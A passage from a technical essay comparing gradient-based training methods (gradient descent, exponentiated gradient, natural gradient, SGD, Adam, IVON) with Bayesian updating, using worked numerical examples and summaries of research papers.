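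The result disproved a conjecture that no neural network trained by gradient descent could learn the Hadamard task efficiently. But the advantage comes from the missing connections, not from depth alone. When Amid and Warmuth put back the other 16,256 connections between inputs and hidden units, starting them at zero, the error again fell only linearly.

Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, proved a general form of this. They flipped the sign of each row and its label at random, so that the labels alone carried no information. After k of the d examples, the expected error is at least 1 − k/d for any network with a fully connected input layer that is trained by gradient descent from starting weights that favour no direction. If we rotate all the inputs, the weights of such a network rotate with them and its predictions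 stay the same. Training therefore doesn't favour a single input over a combination of many. Most ordinary networks have a first layer of roughly this type, so the squared model is a poor guide to how they treat their raw inputs.

### Sparse solutions and the starting scale

When there are fewer examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) describes the one that gradient flow reaches in a diagonal network as the solution of a minimisation problem with a Bregman divergence. For the simple squared model, it is the perfect fit with the lowest KL divergence from the starting weights. Since these weights need not sum to 1, the divergence has the extended form

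sum over the inputs of w × ln(w ÷ starting w) − w + starting w

If every starting weight is a tiny number α², the logarithm is close to ln(1/α²) for any weight of ordinary size. The divergence is then roughly ln(1/α²) times the sum of the weights, so the flow finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum. Such solutions tend to be sparse, with many weights at or near zero. If the weights are shares of belief, they always sum to 1, so every perfect fit has the same sum and the flow finds the one closest to the prior in KL divergence.

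Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out what happens at every starting scale. They allowed negative coefficients by writing each one as the difference of two squares, with both parameters starting at α. Suppose there is a single example with inputs 2 and 1 and the label 2. Their formula gives these solutions:

| α | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
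|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

With a large α, the result has the smallest sum of squares, which plain gradient descent also finds when it starts from zero. The parameters hardly change relative to their size, as in wide networks whose features stay fixed. With a small α, the result approaches 1 and 0, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

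The difference matters most when few inputs are relevant. Woodworth and colleagues note that the number of examples needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs if α is small, but with the number of inputs if α is large. However, training takes longer to move away from zero when α is small. Some problems also need an exponentially small α, although this requirement is much milder with three or more layers. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, the standard starting scales were near the boundary between the two regimes.

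The starting weights are only partly analogous to a prior. Multiplying every prior weight by the same constant has no effect on a Bayesian posterior, but rescaling the starting weights this way can change the solution completely. The relative sizes of the weights are also all that matters in a Bayesian prior, whereas Woodworth and colleagues show that the relative sizes of the starting weights affect the solution when α is large but stop mattering as α approaches zero.

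### Hypentropy

Ghai, Hazan and Singer (2019), in *Exponentiated Gradient Meets Gradient Descent*, had already built an update that moves between the two regimes. It is mirror descent with a function they call hypentropy:

new weight = β × sinh(arcsinh(old weight ÷ β) − η × gradient component)

Arcsinh is nearly linear for small numbers and behaves like a logarithm for large ones. Weights much larger than β therefore change by multiplication, and weights much smaller than β change by addition. With β = 0.001 and η × gradient = −1, a weight of 0.1 grows to 0.272, almost exactly e times its old value, while a weight of 0 rises to 0.0012. A hypentropy weight can therefore leave zero and change sign. Woodworth and colleagues' difference of squares follows the same rule in continuous time, with β equal to 2α².

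The regret bounds of Ghai and colleagues vary with β as expected. With 1,000 inputs, 10,000 rounds, gradient components between −1 and 1, and coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the bound is about 1,200 when β is 1/1,000. It can be as high as 12,650 when β is 1 or more.

### Theory since 2025

Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, extends the analysis from the end of training to the whole run. The lasso minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Berthier shows that, with tiny initial weights, the average of the network's coefficients up to a given time approximately solves a lasso problem whose penalty shrinks as training continues. The match is exact under a condition on how the lasso solution changes with the penalty. Of 1,000 small random problems, 76% met this condition. In the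 examples shown, including those that failed the condition, the lasso objective was within 4% of its minimum.

This gives training a partly Bayesian interpretation. With normally distributed noise, the lasso solution is the peak of a posterior whose prior density falls exponentially with the size of each coefficient. But the peak is a single point and doesn't show how uncertain the posterior is.

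*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) covers a broader class of diagonal networks and finds a modified penalty, which can differ between inputs and between positive and negative coefficients. The preference for sparse solutions therefore depends on how the network computes each coefficient from its parameters.

*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies less restricted networks, in which each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of all the inputs. The units have to learn which directions in the input matter. Early in training, the overlap between a unit's direction and a correct one grows at a rate proportional to itself, so a small overlap grows exponentially and a zero overlap stays at zero. Many parameter settings fit perfectly, and training ends at the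 one closest to its random starting point.

### Parameters at zero and inputs that change

In the squared model, a parameter at zero has a gradient of 2 × 0 × g = 0 and never moves. Bayes' rule likewise keeps a hypothesis with zero weight at zero, but a network that starts with every parameter at zero cannot learn anything. A large step can also eliminate a hypothesis permanently. If a hypothesis gave the outcome probability 0.135, its log loss is 2, and one step of size 1/4 sets its weight to zero, whereas Bayes' rule would only reduce it.

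A larger obstacle is that all the exact results treat the inputs as fixed. In the running example, A's and B's predictions never change, so the product of each one's past probabilities measures how well it has done. In a deep network, the inputs to a later layer are features that earlier layers are still learning. A connection may have grown because its feature was useful early in training, and the feature may since have changed. The connection's size then no longer reflects the evidence for any one hypothesis.

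Berthier says nobody yet knows how to describe the corresponding preference in more complex networks. The rule that the diagonal results suggest fails even for factorising a full matrix, a modest step beyond the diagonal case.

Ghai and colleagues tested hypentropy on a small image classifier with two convolutional layers. When they adjusted the learning rate so that weights near zero took steps of the same size for each β, the loss curves were very similar across a wide range of β. Smaller values of β produced sparser weights, so the form of the update changed which solution the network found but had little effect on how well it fitted the data.

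## Gradient descent as updating a Gaussian belief of fixed width

Ordinary gradient descent on unrestricted parameters also matches a multiplicative update exactly if every possible parameter setting counts as a hypothesis. The current parameters are then the centre of a probability density over those settings.

### The theorem and its proof

Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove this for Hedge, which they call exponential weights. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the starting parameters, with the same variance σ² in every direction. The learner replaces each loss with its straight-line approximation at the current mean, so a parameter value w has loss g × w, where g is the gradient at that mean.

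The proof needs only one parameter. If the current mean is m, the density at w is proportional to

e^(−(w − m)² ÷ 2σ²)

Hedge multiplies this by e^(−ηgw), so the exponent becomes

−(w² − 2mw + m² + 2σ²ηgw) ÷ 2σ²

Inside the brackets, the terms that contain w are w² − 2w(m − σ²ηg). Expanding (w − (m − σ²ηg))² gives the same terms plus a constant, and constants disappear when we rescale the density. The new density is therefore also normal, with the same variance σ² and

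new mean = old mean − σ²η × gradient

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of σ²η. With many parameters, the exponent is a sum of such expressions, and the same algebra applies to each.

Only the product σ²η, which is the learning rate, affects the mean. A learning rate of 0.01 is equally consistent with a narrow belief (variance 0.01, η = 1) and a broad one (variance 1, η = 0.01). So we cannot use the theorem to infer a learner's uncertainty from its learning rate alone.

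Van der Hoeven and colleagues extend the result to mirror descent. For a broad class of distances, the parameters are again the mean of a belief that Hedge updates, but the prior has a different shape. For example, a Poisson prior on each parameter gives EG without the rescaling. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so this belief changes width, but only because its mean moves.

### Why the belief never narrows

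A straight-line loss has the same slope everywhere, so multiplying by e^(−ηgw) changes the ratio between the densities at w and w + 1 by the same factor for every w. This moves a bell curve sideways without changing its shape. Only a loss that rises on both sides of some value can narrow the curve, so the belief in the theorem keeps the same width after any number of gradient steps. Koolen (2016) writes in a blog post on the same correspondence that gradient descent "does not learn the covariance", meaning the widths of the belief and the correlations between parameters.

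This also limits the sense in which the update is Bayesian. With η = 1, it would be Bayes' rule if the probability of the observation were proportional to e^(−gw), but this is impossible because e^(−gw) grows without limit in one direction and a probability cannot exceed 1. The linearised loss is therefore a substitute for a likelihood, and it omits information about how precisely an observation determines the parameter.

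### Step sizes and certainty

With a curved loss, the same calculation gives a belief that does narrow. Suppose we want to estimate a mean, our prior for it is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation y equals the mean plus normal noise with variance 1. Apart from a constant, the log loss is (w − y)² ÷ 2, and its gradient at the current estimate m is m − y. Let P be the variance of the current belief. Completing the square now gives

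new variance = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ P + 1)

new mean = m − new variance × (m − y)

This is a gradient step whose learning rate equals the new variance. Each observation adds 1 to the inverse of the variance, so the rate at step t is 1/(1 + t). For the observations 2, 0, 1 and 1, the results are:

| Observation | Step size and new variance | Bayesian mean | Mean with constant step 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
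| 0 | 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 0.8 | 0.875 |

The step size at each point in training therefore corresponds to a level of certainty in the current estimate. In this model, a step of size K suits a learner whose current estimate counts for as much as (1 − K) ÷ K observations. With a constant step of 0.01, the estimate counts for as much as 99 observations both at the start of training and after a million examples.

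Van der Hoeven and colleagues give the general schedule for losses whose curvature is at least α:

step size = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (ησ²) + αt)

Setting all three constants to 1 gives the steps in the table. The more common schedule 1 ÷ (αt) is the limit for an infinitely broad prior. Under that schedule, the first observation replaces the starting value, and the estimates in the example are 2, 1, 1 and 1.

Knowing the curvature also improves the guarantees. Suppose the observations lie between 0 and 1, the learner starts at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. Over 10,000 rounds, Koolen's bounds on the regret are 100 for the best constant step, 0.01, and about 5.1 for steps of 1/(1 + t). These are worst-case bounds, and the first also applies to losses with no curvature, so the difference in practice can be much smaller.

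### The order test

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one likelihood per observation, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. If the hypotheses treat the order of the data as irrelevant, a Bayesian must reach the same posterior whatever order the data arrive in. We can test any learner for this property without knowing its prior.

With a constant step of 0.5, the result of gradient descent depends on the order of the data. It ends at 0.875 when the data arrive as 2, 0, 1, 1 and at 1.1875 when they arrive as 1, 1, 0, 2. Bayes' rule gives 0.8 for both orders. The constant step gives the latest observation a weight of 1/2, the earlier ones 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, going back in time, and the starting value the remaining 1/16. Bayes' rule gives the four observations and the prior mean a weight of 1/5 each.

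The order of the data affects the result because each linearised cost depends on the mean when the observation arrives. The observation 2 produces a gradient of −2 if it comes first, when the mean is 0, and −1.625 if it comes last, when the mean is 0.375. Reversing the data therefore changes the factors that multiply the belief, whereas in Hedge it changes only the order in which they are multiplied, which is irrelevant.

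Shrinking the step solves the problem here because every observation is equally informative, but it does not do so in general. Suppose a learner predicts w × x, with the same prior and noise as before, and sees two examples, first x = 1 with y = 1, then x = 2 with y = 0. The Bayesian estimate of w is 1/6 in either order. Gradient steps of 1/2 and 1/3 give −0.167 in this order and 0.333 in reverse. The example with x = 2 carries four times as much information about w, but the step size depends only on how many examples the learner has seen. Methods that also update the covariance can account for this difference.

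Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A learner that ignores the data altogether also passes.

### The constant step as a filter for a drifting mean

The constant step is exactly right if the mean instead moves between observations, by a random amount with average 0 and variance q. Old observations then describe a mean that has since changed, so a Bayesian estimating the current mean should give them less weight. The Kalman filter is the standard algorithm for computing this estimate.

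Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, set out the steps. Let P be the variance of the belief before an observation, with noise of variance 1. The estimate moves a fraction K of the way to the observation, where

K = P ÷ (P + 1)

The fraction K is called the gain. After the observation, the variance of the belief is also K. The drift then adds q, so the variance before the next observation is K + q. In the long run, the narrowing and the widening balance, and P = K + q. Since P is also K ÷ (1 − K), this means

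q = K² ÷ (1 − K)

For a gain of 0.5, the drift variance is 0.5 and P is 1. The prior in the example already has variance 1, so the gain is 0.5 from the first observation. Gradient descent with a constant step of 0.5 therefore gives the exact Bayesian estimates, 0.875 and 1.1875, for a mean that drifts this much. They differ because the final observation, which is the most informative about the current mean, is 1 in one case and 2 in the other.

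Smaller steps imply much slower drift. A step of 0.01 corresponds to a drift variance of about 0.0001, so the mean typically moves by a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation between observations. The last 69 observations then carry about half of the total weight.

The belief has a fixed width in both the theorem and the filter, but for different reasons. In the theorem, the linearised losses contain no information about precision. In the filter, each observation halves the variance from 1 to 0.5, and the drift then raises it back to 1. With η = 1, the theorem's belief has variance 0.5, so it is identical to the filter's belief just after an observation.

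The filter also explains schedules that start high and level off. With a drift variance of 0.5 and no initial knowledge, the gains are 1, 0.6, 0.52 and then nearly 0.5. Without drift, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and continue towards zero. *Performance Limits of Stochastic Sub-Gradient Learning, Part I* (2015) points out that shrinking the steps like this eliminates the noise but also the ability to track change. Suppose the true mean is 0 for 1,000 observations and then jumps to 1. After 100 more observations, steps of 1/(1 + t) have moved the average estimate only to 0.09, while a constant step of 0.05 has moved it to 0.99. If the mean never jumps, the constant step is worse because its estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, compared with 0.03 for the shrinking steps after 1,000 observations.

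A constant step size discounts the prior along with the old data. For a more general version of the filter, *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (2017) shows that keeping the prior's influence corresponds partly to weight decay, which pulls the parameters back towards their prior values at every step.

### How long a document's effect lasts in a language model

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how the effect of a single document fades during training. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion parameters. This stage covers 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 23,852 updates. They replaced 0.135% of the text with their own documents, choosing one by coin flip from each of 7,814 pairs of similar length and difficulty.

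The institute had released its own run with the same data order, so Banaei and colleagues could compare models whose training data differed only in the replaced text. For each document, they measured how much its average log probability per token rose relative to the original run. They then subtracted the rise for the document's partner, which the model had never seen. This removes the effect of training on similar documents.

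For documents inserted once, the effect jumped at the insertion and then faded. After 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 68% of the peak effect remained, falling to 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The effect actually faded somewhat more than these figures show, because the model was saved only every 1,000 updates and never right after an insertion.

In the final model, however, early and late documents had left nearly equal effects. The learning rate fell linearly to zero during this stage, so early documents had a larger initial effect:

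| Inserted | Peak effect per token | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 0.018 in both rows. Banaei and colleagues stress that this cancellation depends on the schedule, and that someone who looked only at the final model would have wrongly concluded that nothing had faded.

The fading alone is not evidence against Bayesian updating. When a Bayesian estimates a fixed mean from the four observations above, the weight of the first also falls, from 1/2 when it arrives to 1/5 at the end. The fourth starts and ends at 1/5. Early observations therefore start with more weight and lose more of it, as in the language model. The comparison is loose, though, because the four observations all concern one number, whereas learning from one document need not reduce the weight of another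 on an unrelated subject.

### Order effects in other models

Other training runs do leave a clear record of the order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) in effect tested Pythia and OLMo language models for such a record. The developers had shuffled the training data, so an example's position should be unrelated to its content. But the models tended to give higher probability to examples from later in training, a pattern that a Bayesian who considered the order irrelevant would not show. The pattern is very noisy for individual examples but obvious over many. In all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about once in 100 million times or less. A model trained separately, on data in a different order, showed almost no correlation.

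A model can retain data from earlier in training better than the most recent data. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested finished models on their own training batches, in training order. In models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, the loss was often lowest on batches from some way before the end. For instance, when the learning rate dropped to 1% of its maximum after 70% of training, the loss was lowest on batches from before the drop.

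For example, if the four observations get steps of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, their final weights are 0.20, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.10. The second has the most weight because it got a large step and only small steps followed. Bergsma and colleagues apply the same formula to AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, with the learning rate times the weight decay as the step size. The formula alone overestimates how well models retain early batches, so they add a correction for the time since the start of training, reasoning that the best parameters for a batch shift as training continues.

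### Which of these effects would a Bayesian who expects drift show?

A Bayesian who expects drift also favours recent data, even if someone has secretly shuffled them. The result of Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore rules out only Bayesian updating with hypotheses under which the order of the data doesn't matter. If a Bayesian were unsure whether the mean drifts, shuffled data would gradually convince them that it was fixed, and the gains would shrink towards zero. A learning-rate schedule that developers set in advance does not respond to the data in this way.

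The best value for one parameter of a network may still drift when the data are shuffled, because it depends on the other parameters, which are also changing. This is a good reason to discount old gradients, since they may no longer apply, but it is not evidence of change in the world that the data describe.

We can also too easily find Bayesian beliefs that fit a given schedule. In the one-parameter model, any sequence of steps between 0 and 1 is optimal for some combination of drift and noise. For example, the steps 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 are optimal for a fixed mean if the noise variances of the four observations are 1, 0.5, 2.25 and 2.025. We therefore learn something about a training run from the Bayesian reading only if we have independent grounds for those beliefs.

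Expected drift does not explain why a network loses one ability while it trains on something else. A Bayesian who tracks two unrelated means and observes only the second keeps the same estimate of the first but becomes less certain of it. Training a neural network on one subject changes parameters that it also uses for other subjects. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on new data can damage earlier abilities and that mixing in some of the original training data greatly reduces the damage. A Bayesian would not need to see the old data again and would be wrong to count them as new evidence.

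The two also differ after a gap in observations. If ten rounds pass without an observation and each adds drift with variance 0.5, the variance of the belief grows from 0.5 to 5.5, and the next observation gets a gain of 0.85. Gradient descent with a constant step would still use 0.5. So a Bayesian who expects drift should relearn a neglected subject in larger steps.

Such a Bayesian can also estimate what the mean was at earlier times. After the observations 2, 0, 1 and 1, the best estimate of the current mean is 0.875, and the first observation has a weight of only 1/16 in it. The best estimate of the mean at the time of the first observation is 0.83, and the first observation has the largest weight in it, 0.34. Calculating this second estimate requires a record of earlier data or estimates, which gradient descent discards.

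Finally, a single gain discounts all observations of the same age equally, but forgetting in networks also depends on content. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained to follow instructions. After further training on chemistry text, the model's loss on 50,000 of the instruction examples rose least for those that the original model, before instruction training, had already predicted well.

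## Natural gradients and the approximations that lead to SGD and Adam

To let a Gaussian belief change its width as well as its position, we can run gradient descent on the belief's parameters, such as its mean and variance. The result depends on how we measure the size of a step. Moving the mean by 1 hardly alters a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100, but if the standard deviation is 0.1, the old and new beliefs barely overlap.

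The natural gradient measures steps by how much the distribution changes. If one parameter changes by a small amount d, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately

½ × F × d²

F is the Fisher information. With several parameters, it becomes the Fisher matrix, with a row and a column for each parameter. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by F, or multiplied by the inverse of the matrix. Khan and Rue (2021) derive the natural gradient in *The Bayesian Learning Rule* from the trade-off behind gradient descent, by penalising KL divergence instead of squared distance between parameters.

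### The correction for softmax weights

In the running example, A starts with weight w = 0.01. If we fix B's logit at zero, A's logit equals its log odds. Raising it by a small amount changes w by w × (1 − w) times that amount, so the gradient of the averaged loss is

w × (1 − w) × (A's log loss − B's log loss) = 0.0099 × (−2.197) = −0.0218

The Fisher information of this logit is also w × (1 − w). Dividing the gradient by it leaves −2.197, so a step of length 1 raises A's log odds by 2.197, exactly as Bayes' rule does, for any starting weights. With more hypotheses, the same cancellation happens for every logit, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the softmax output. Equally good hypotheses therefore keep the ratio of their weights, unlike under the plain softmax gradient that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed.

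On the mixture loss, the natural gradient gives EG instead, with the same large overshoot as before. The natural gradient removes the softmax function's distortion but not the difference between the two losses.

*Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (Khan, 2025) gives the general reason for the match. Many common families of distributions, including Gaussians and weights on a list of hypotheses, have two natural sets of coordinates. For the list, these are the logits and the weights. The natural gradient in the first set equals the ordinary gradient in the second. Because the averaged loss is linear in the weights, a large step is as accurate as a small one.

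### One step per observation

The same argument works for some beliefs over continuous parameters. In *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)*, Jones, Chang and Murphy (2024) propose taking one natural-gradient step from the current belief for each observation, with step size 1. The step increases the log probability of the observation, averaged over the current belief. They prove that this is exact Bayesian updating for conjugate models, in which the prior and posterior have the same mathematical form.

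A coin with an unknown bias is a simple case. Let θ be the log odds of heads, let y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let A(θ) = ln(1 + e^θ). The log probability of a toss is then y × θ − A(θ). The conjugate prior is the Beta distribution, whose density over θ is proportional to

e^(h × θ − n × A(θ))

Here h works like a count of heads and n like a count of tosses. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by e^(y × θ − A(θ)), which adds y to h and 1 to n.

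For the natural-gradient step, we average the log probability over the belief:

y × (average of θ) + 1 × (average of −A(θ))

The two averages are the second set of coordinates for a Beta belief, and h and n are the first. The gradient with respect to the averages is (y, 1), and adding it to (h, n) gives the same result as Bayes' rule. For example, a uniform prior on the coin's bias has h = 1 and n = 2. One head gives h = 2 and n = 3, so the predicted probability of another head is 2/3.

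An ordinary gradient step on h and n does much worse. From the same prior, a step of length 1 gives h = 2.64 and n = 1.36, which is not a valid Beta distribution because it would mean more heads than tosses. Even a tiny step lowers n, although seeing a toss should raise it.

The usual objective for approximate Bayesian inference also includes the KL divergence from the prior. Jones and colleagues can omit this term because they take only one step per toss, starting from the prior, where the term's gradient is zero. Without the term, a second step on the same toss would count the toss twice.

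### Neural networks without conjugate priors

Neural network parameters have no convenient conjugate prior, so Jones and colleagues use a Gaussian belief, and the match with Bayes' rule becomes approximate. The best Gaussian satisfies an equation that involves the gradient at the new belief, but BONG uses the gradient at the old belief because only that one is available before the step.

In the main experiment, a network with 57,722 parameters learned to classify handwritten digits from the first 2,000 images of MNIST. BONG had a lower log loss on test images than a version with ordinary gradients. It also did better than repeated natural-gradient steps that included the KL term, although the best version of that method came close using much more computation. On data from a robot arm, with an 881-parameter network, the two natural-gradient methods were indistinguishable once the repeated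 method's learning rate was well tuned. BONG needs no such tuning because its step length is always 1.

Predictions from the mean alone were about as good as the best predictions that used the whole belief, which weakens the Bayesian interpretation of these results. Jones and colleagues averaged over the belief either by sampling 100 parameter settings or by replacing the network with a linear approximation around the mean, and the linear approximation did better. The experiments measure how useful the predictions are, not how close the belief is to the exact posterior, and the networks are small by current standards.

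### The Bayesian learning rule

Khan and Rue make a broader claim: that many standard training algorithms are special cases of one rule. They start from the minimisation problem behind Hedge, restrict the choice of belief to a family of distributions, and search that family by natural gradient descent. With learning rate ρ, the rule is

new coordinates = (1 − ρ) × old coordinates + ρ × natural gradient of the average of (log likelihood + log prior)

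The coordinates here correspond to logits. In a conjugate model, setting the learning rate ρ to 1 gives the exact posterior in one step from any starting belief. With lower rates, the rule approaches the posterior gradually. Each step in the basic version uses the whole dataset, so the intermediate beliefs are successive approximations to the same posterior rather than posteriors for growing amounts of data.

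For a Gaussian belief about one parameter, the rule updates the precision, which is the inverse of the variance, and the mean:

new precision = (1 − ρ) × old precision + ρ × average curvature

new mean = old mean − ρ × average gradient ÷ new precision

The loss now includes the negative log prior, and both averages are over the belief. Where the loss curves sharply, small changes in the parameter make the predictions much worse, so the belief becomes narrow.

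### From a posterior to Newton's method

Using a Gaussian is already an approximation, because it can't represent a posterior that is skewed or has several peaks. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, leaves its predictions unchanged, so the posterior normally has a matching peak for every such swap. A single Gaussian has to fit one peak or spread over the poor solutions between peaks. Khan and Rue also derive a version that uses a mixture of Gaussians and can find several minima in one run.

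The next approximation replaces the gradient and curvature averaged over the belief with their values at its mean. With ρ = 1, this gives Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature and so moves to the minimum of a parabola fitted to the loss. The curvature still sets the belief's width, but the width no longer affects how the mean moves.

Averaging the loss over a Gaussian, instead of evaluating it only at the mean, matters when minima differ in sharpness. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. Averaging over a Gaussian centred on each minimum with variance 0.01 adds half the curvature times the variance, which gives average losses of 0.5 and 0.105. The flatter minimum therefore has the lower average loss, even though its loss at the mean is higher.

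### From Newton's method to Adam and SGD

The full curvature matrix of a large network is too big to store, because its number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. A diagonal version keeps one precision per parameter and ignores correlations. Suppose two parameters have independent priors with variance 1, and the data measure only their sum, with noise variance 0.01. Each parameter's true posterior variance is 0.50, since raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. The diagonal approximation gives 0.0099, which greatly understates the uncertainty about each parameter.

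RMSprop and Adam are popular algorithms that give each parameter its own step size. Several more changes lead from the diagonal rule to RMSprop:

- Noisy minibatch gradients replace full gradients.
- The squared minibatch gradient replaces the curvature. Near a minimum, the gradients of individual examples largely cancel, so the squared average over M examples is only about 1/M of the average square. The implied precision then depends on the batch size, which is not evidence about the parameter.
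- The algorithm divides by the square root of this quantity. If one parameter has 100 times the precision of another, its divisor is only 10 times as large.
- The step size and the running average of squared gradients get separate rates, so one learning rate no longer controls both the mean and the precision.

Adam also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one. Khan and Rue obtain a related method by adding momentum to their rule. They warn that squared minibatch gradients are a poor substitute for curvature for estimating uncertainty.

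Plain SGD follows from simpler approximations: a Gaussian with a fixed covariance, gradients at the mean, and minibatches. Because the covariance is again fixed, the update doesn't measure uncertainty. The prior appears only as a penalty in the loss, such as weight decay, if there is one.

### How large the errors can be

We can check the approximations on a coin whose log odds have a Gaussian prior with mean 0. After one head, the exact posterior is not Gaussian, but its mean and variance are easy to compute numerically. The other rows show a single step of length 1 from the prior:

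| Method | Prior variance 1: mean, variance | Prior variance 100: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | 0.413, 0.829 | 7.85, 38.3 |
| Natural gradient, averaged over the belief | 0.414, 0.829 | 10.2, 20.3 |
| Gradient and curvature at the mean | 0.400, 0.800 | 1.92, 3.85 |
| Gradient at the mean, fixed variance | 0.500, 1 | 50, 100 |

With the narrow prior, all the methods give similar answers because the loss is close to a parabola wherever the prior puts much probability. With the broad prior, their answers differ widely. Using the curvature at the mean makes the variance about ten times too small, because the loss is most curved at zero and nearly straight further out. The fixed-variance step moves the log odds to 50 after one toss, which makes heads practically certain.

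Smaller steps prevent the overshoot but don't correct the underlying error. If we keep the prior in the loss and repeat small gradient steps on the same toss, the log odds settle at 3.36, the peak of the exact posterior, whose mean is 7.85. They settle there whatever fixed variance we attribute to gradient descent.

### Is SGD Bayesian in this sense?

Khan and Rue describe SGD as an instance of their rule, and the derivation is correct. But because it removes parts of a Bayesian calculation, it shows only that the two methods are related, not that the result is close to the posterior. In the coin example, the result can be far from the posterior. The same steps also lead to gradient descent for any differentiable loss, however badly a Gaussian fits the corresponding posterior, so we can't use the derivation to determine whether a particular learner approximates its posterior well.

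Khan and Rue say that the derivation lets us see non-Bayesian solutions as "crude approximations" of Bayesian ones, but they do not claim that successful algorithms work well because the rule produces them. Their stronger argument is a practical one: if SGD and Adam lack specific parts of a Bayesian calculation, putting those parts back should help. They cite an experiment in which an Adam-like method with better curvature estimates and sampled parameters matched Adam's performance and gave better estimates of uncertainty. This supports using the rule to design algorithms. It is also evidence that the missing parts matter, which counts against calling ordinary SGD Bayesian without qualification.

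### Training large networks with a belief over parameters

The current large-scale version is IVON (improved variational online Newton), which keeps a mean and a variance for every parameter. At each step it samples parameters from the distribution these define and computes the gradient there. It estimates the curvature by multiplying the gradient by the sample's displacement from the mean and dividing by the variance. This estimate is correct on average because the gradient grows faster with displacement when the loss is more sharply curved.

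Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) summarise the results so far in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*. When researchers trained the language model GPT-2 from scratch, IVON predicted held-out text better than AdamW, a version of Adam. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with IVON instead of AdamW improved accuracy by 2.8% and calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, by 4.6%. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the whole model. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) describes the change as simply replacing AdamW with IVON.

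The width of IVON's distribution over the weights is partly a design choice. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) scales this width by an adjustable factor so that a language model tries more varied solutions during reinforcement learning. This scaling is a form of tempering, so a good result does not show that the ordinary posterior would have worked as well.

Good performance on large models also doesn't guarantee reliable inference on small ones. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) tested IVON on a network with only 83 weights and found that it diverged in 14 of 20 runs, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. The paper proposes a competing method, but a network this small should be an easy case for approximate Bayesian inference.

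### Why sampling leads to flatter solutions

Sampling the parameters also changes which solution training reaches. The sharpness of a solution is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. When gradient descent trains a deep network with a constant learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, a behavior called the edge of stability. Above 2/η, a step along the most curved direction overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started.

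Random displacements lower this limit because they add noise to the gradient, and the noise is largest in sharply curved directions. Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, give the approximate limit as

sharpness ≈ (2 ÷ η) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ (M × γ))

where M is the number of parameter settings sampled per step and γ is the strength of the average gradient relative to its noise. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 1, the limit is 20 without sampling, 10 with one sample and 18.8 with 16 samples.

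Ghosh and colleagues used a belief of fixed width to test the effect on three types of network that classify small photographs. In all three, sampling led to flatter solutions and higher test accuracy than plain gradient descent. In more detailed tests on one network, wider beliefs and fewer samples gave flatter solutions, although some settings made training diverge.

Marusic and colleagues went further and removed the KL term, so training minimised only the average loss over the belief. They trained a 34-layer image classifier with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples per step. Fewer samples gave flatter solutions and higher accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted test images. With one sample, sharpness fell by less than the factor of two in the example above. They suggest the noise was relatively weak because the belief covered only the parameters of the first and last layers.

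This result is hard to reconcile with a Bayesian explanation of the gains. More samples give a more accurate average over the belief, so if accuracy improved because training followed the Bayesian objective more closely, 16 samples should have done better than one. The benefit seems to come from the sampling noise. Marusic and colleagues describe their work as "variational training rather than variational inference".

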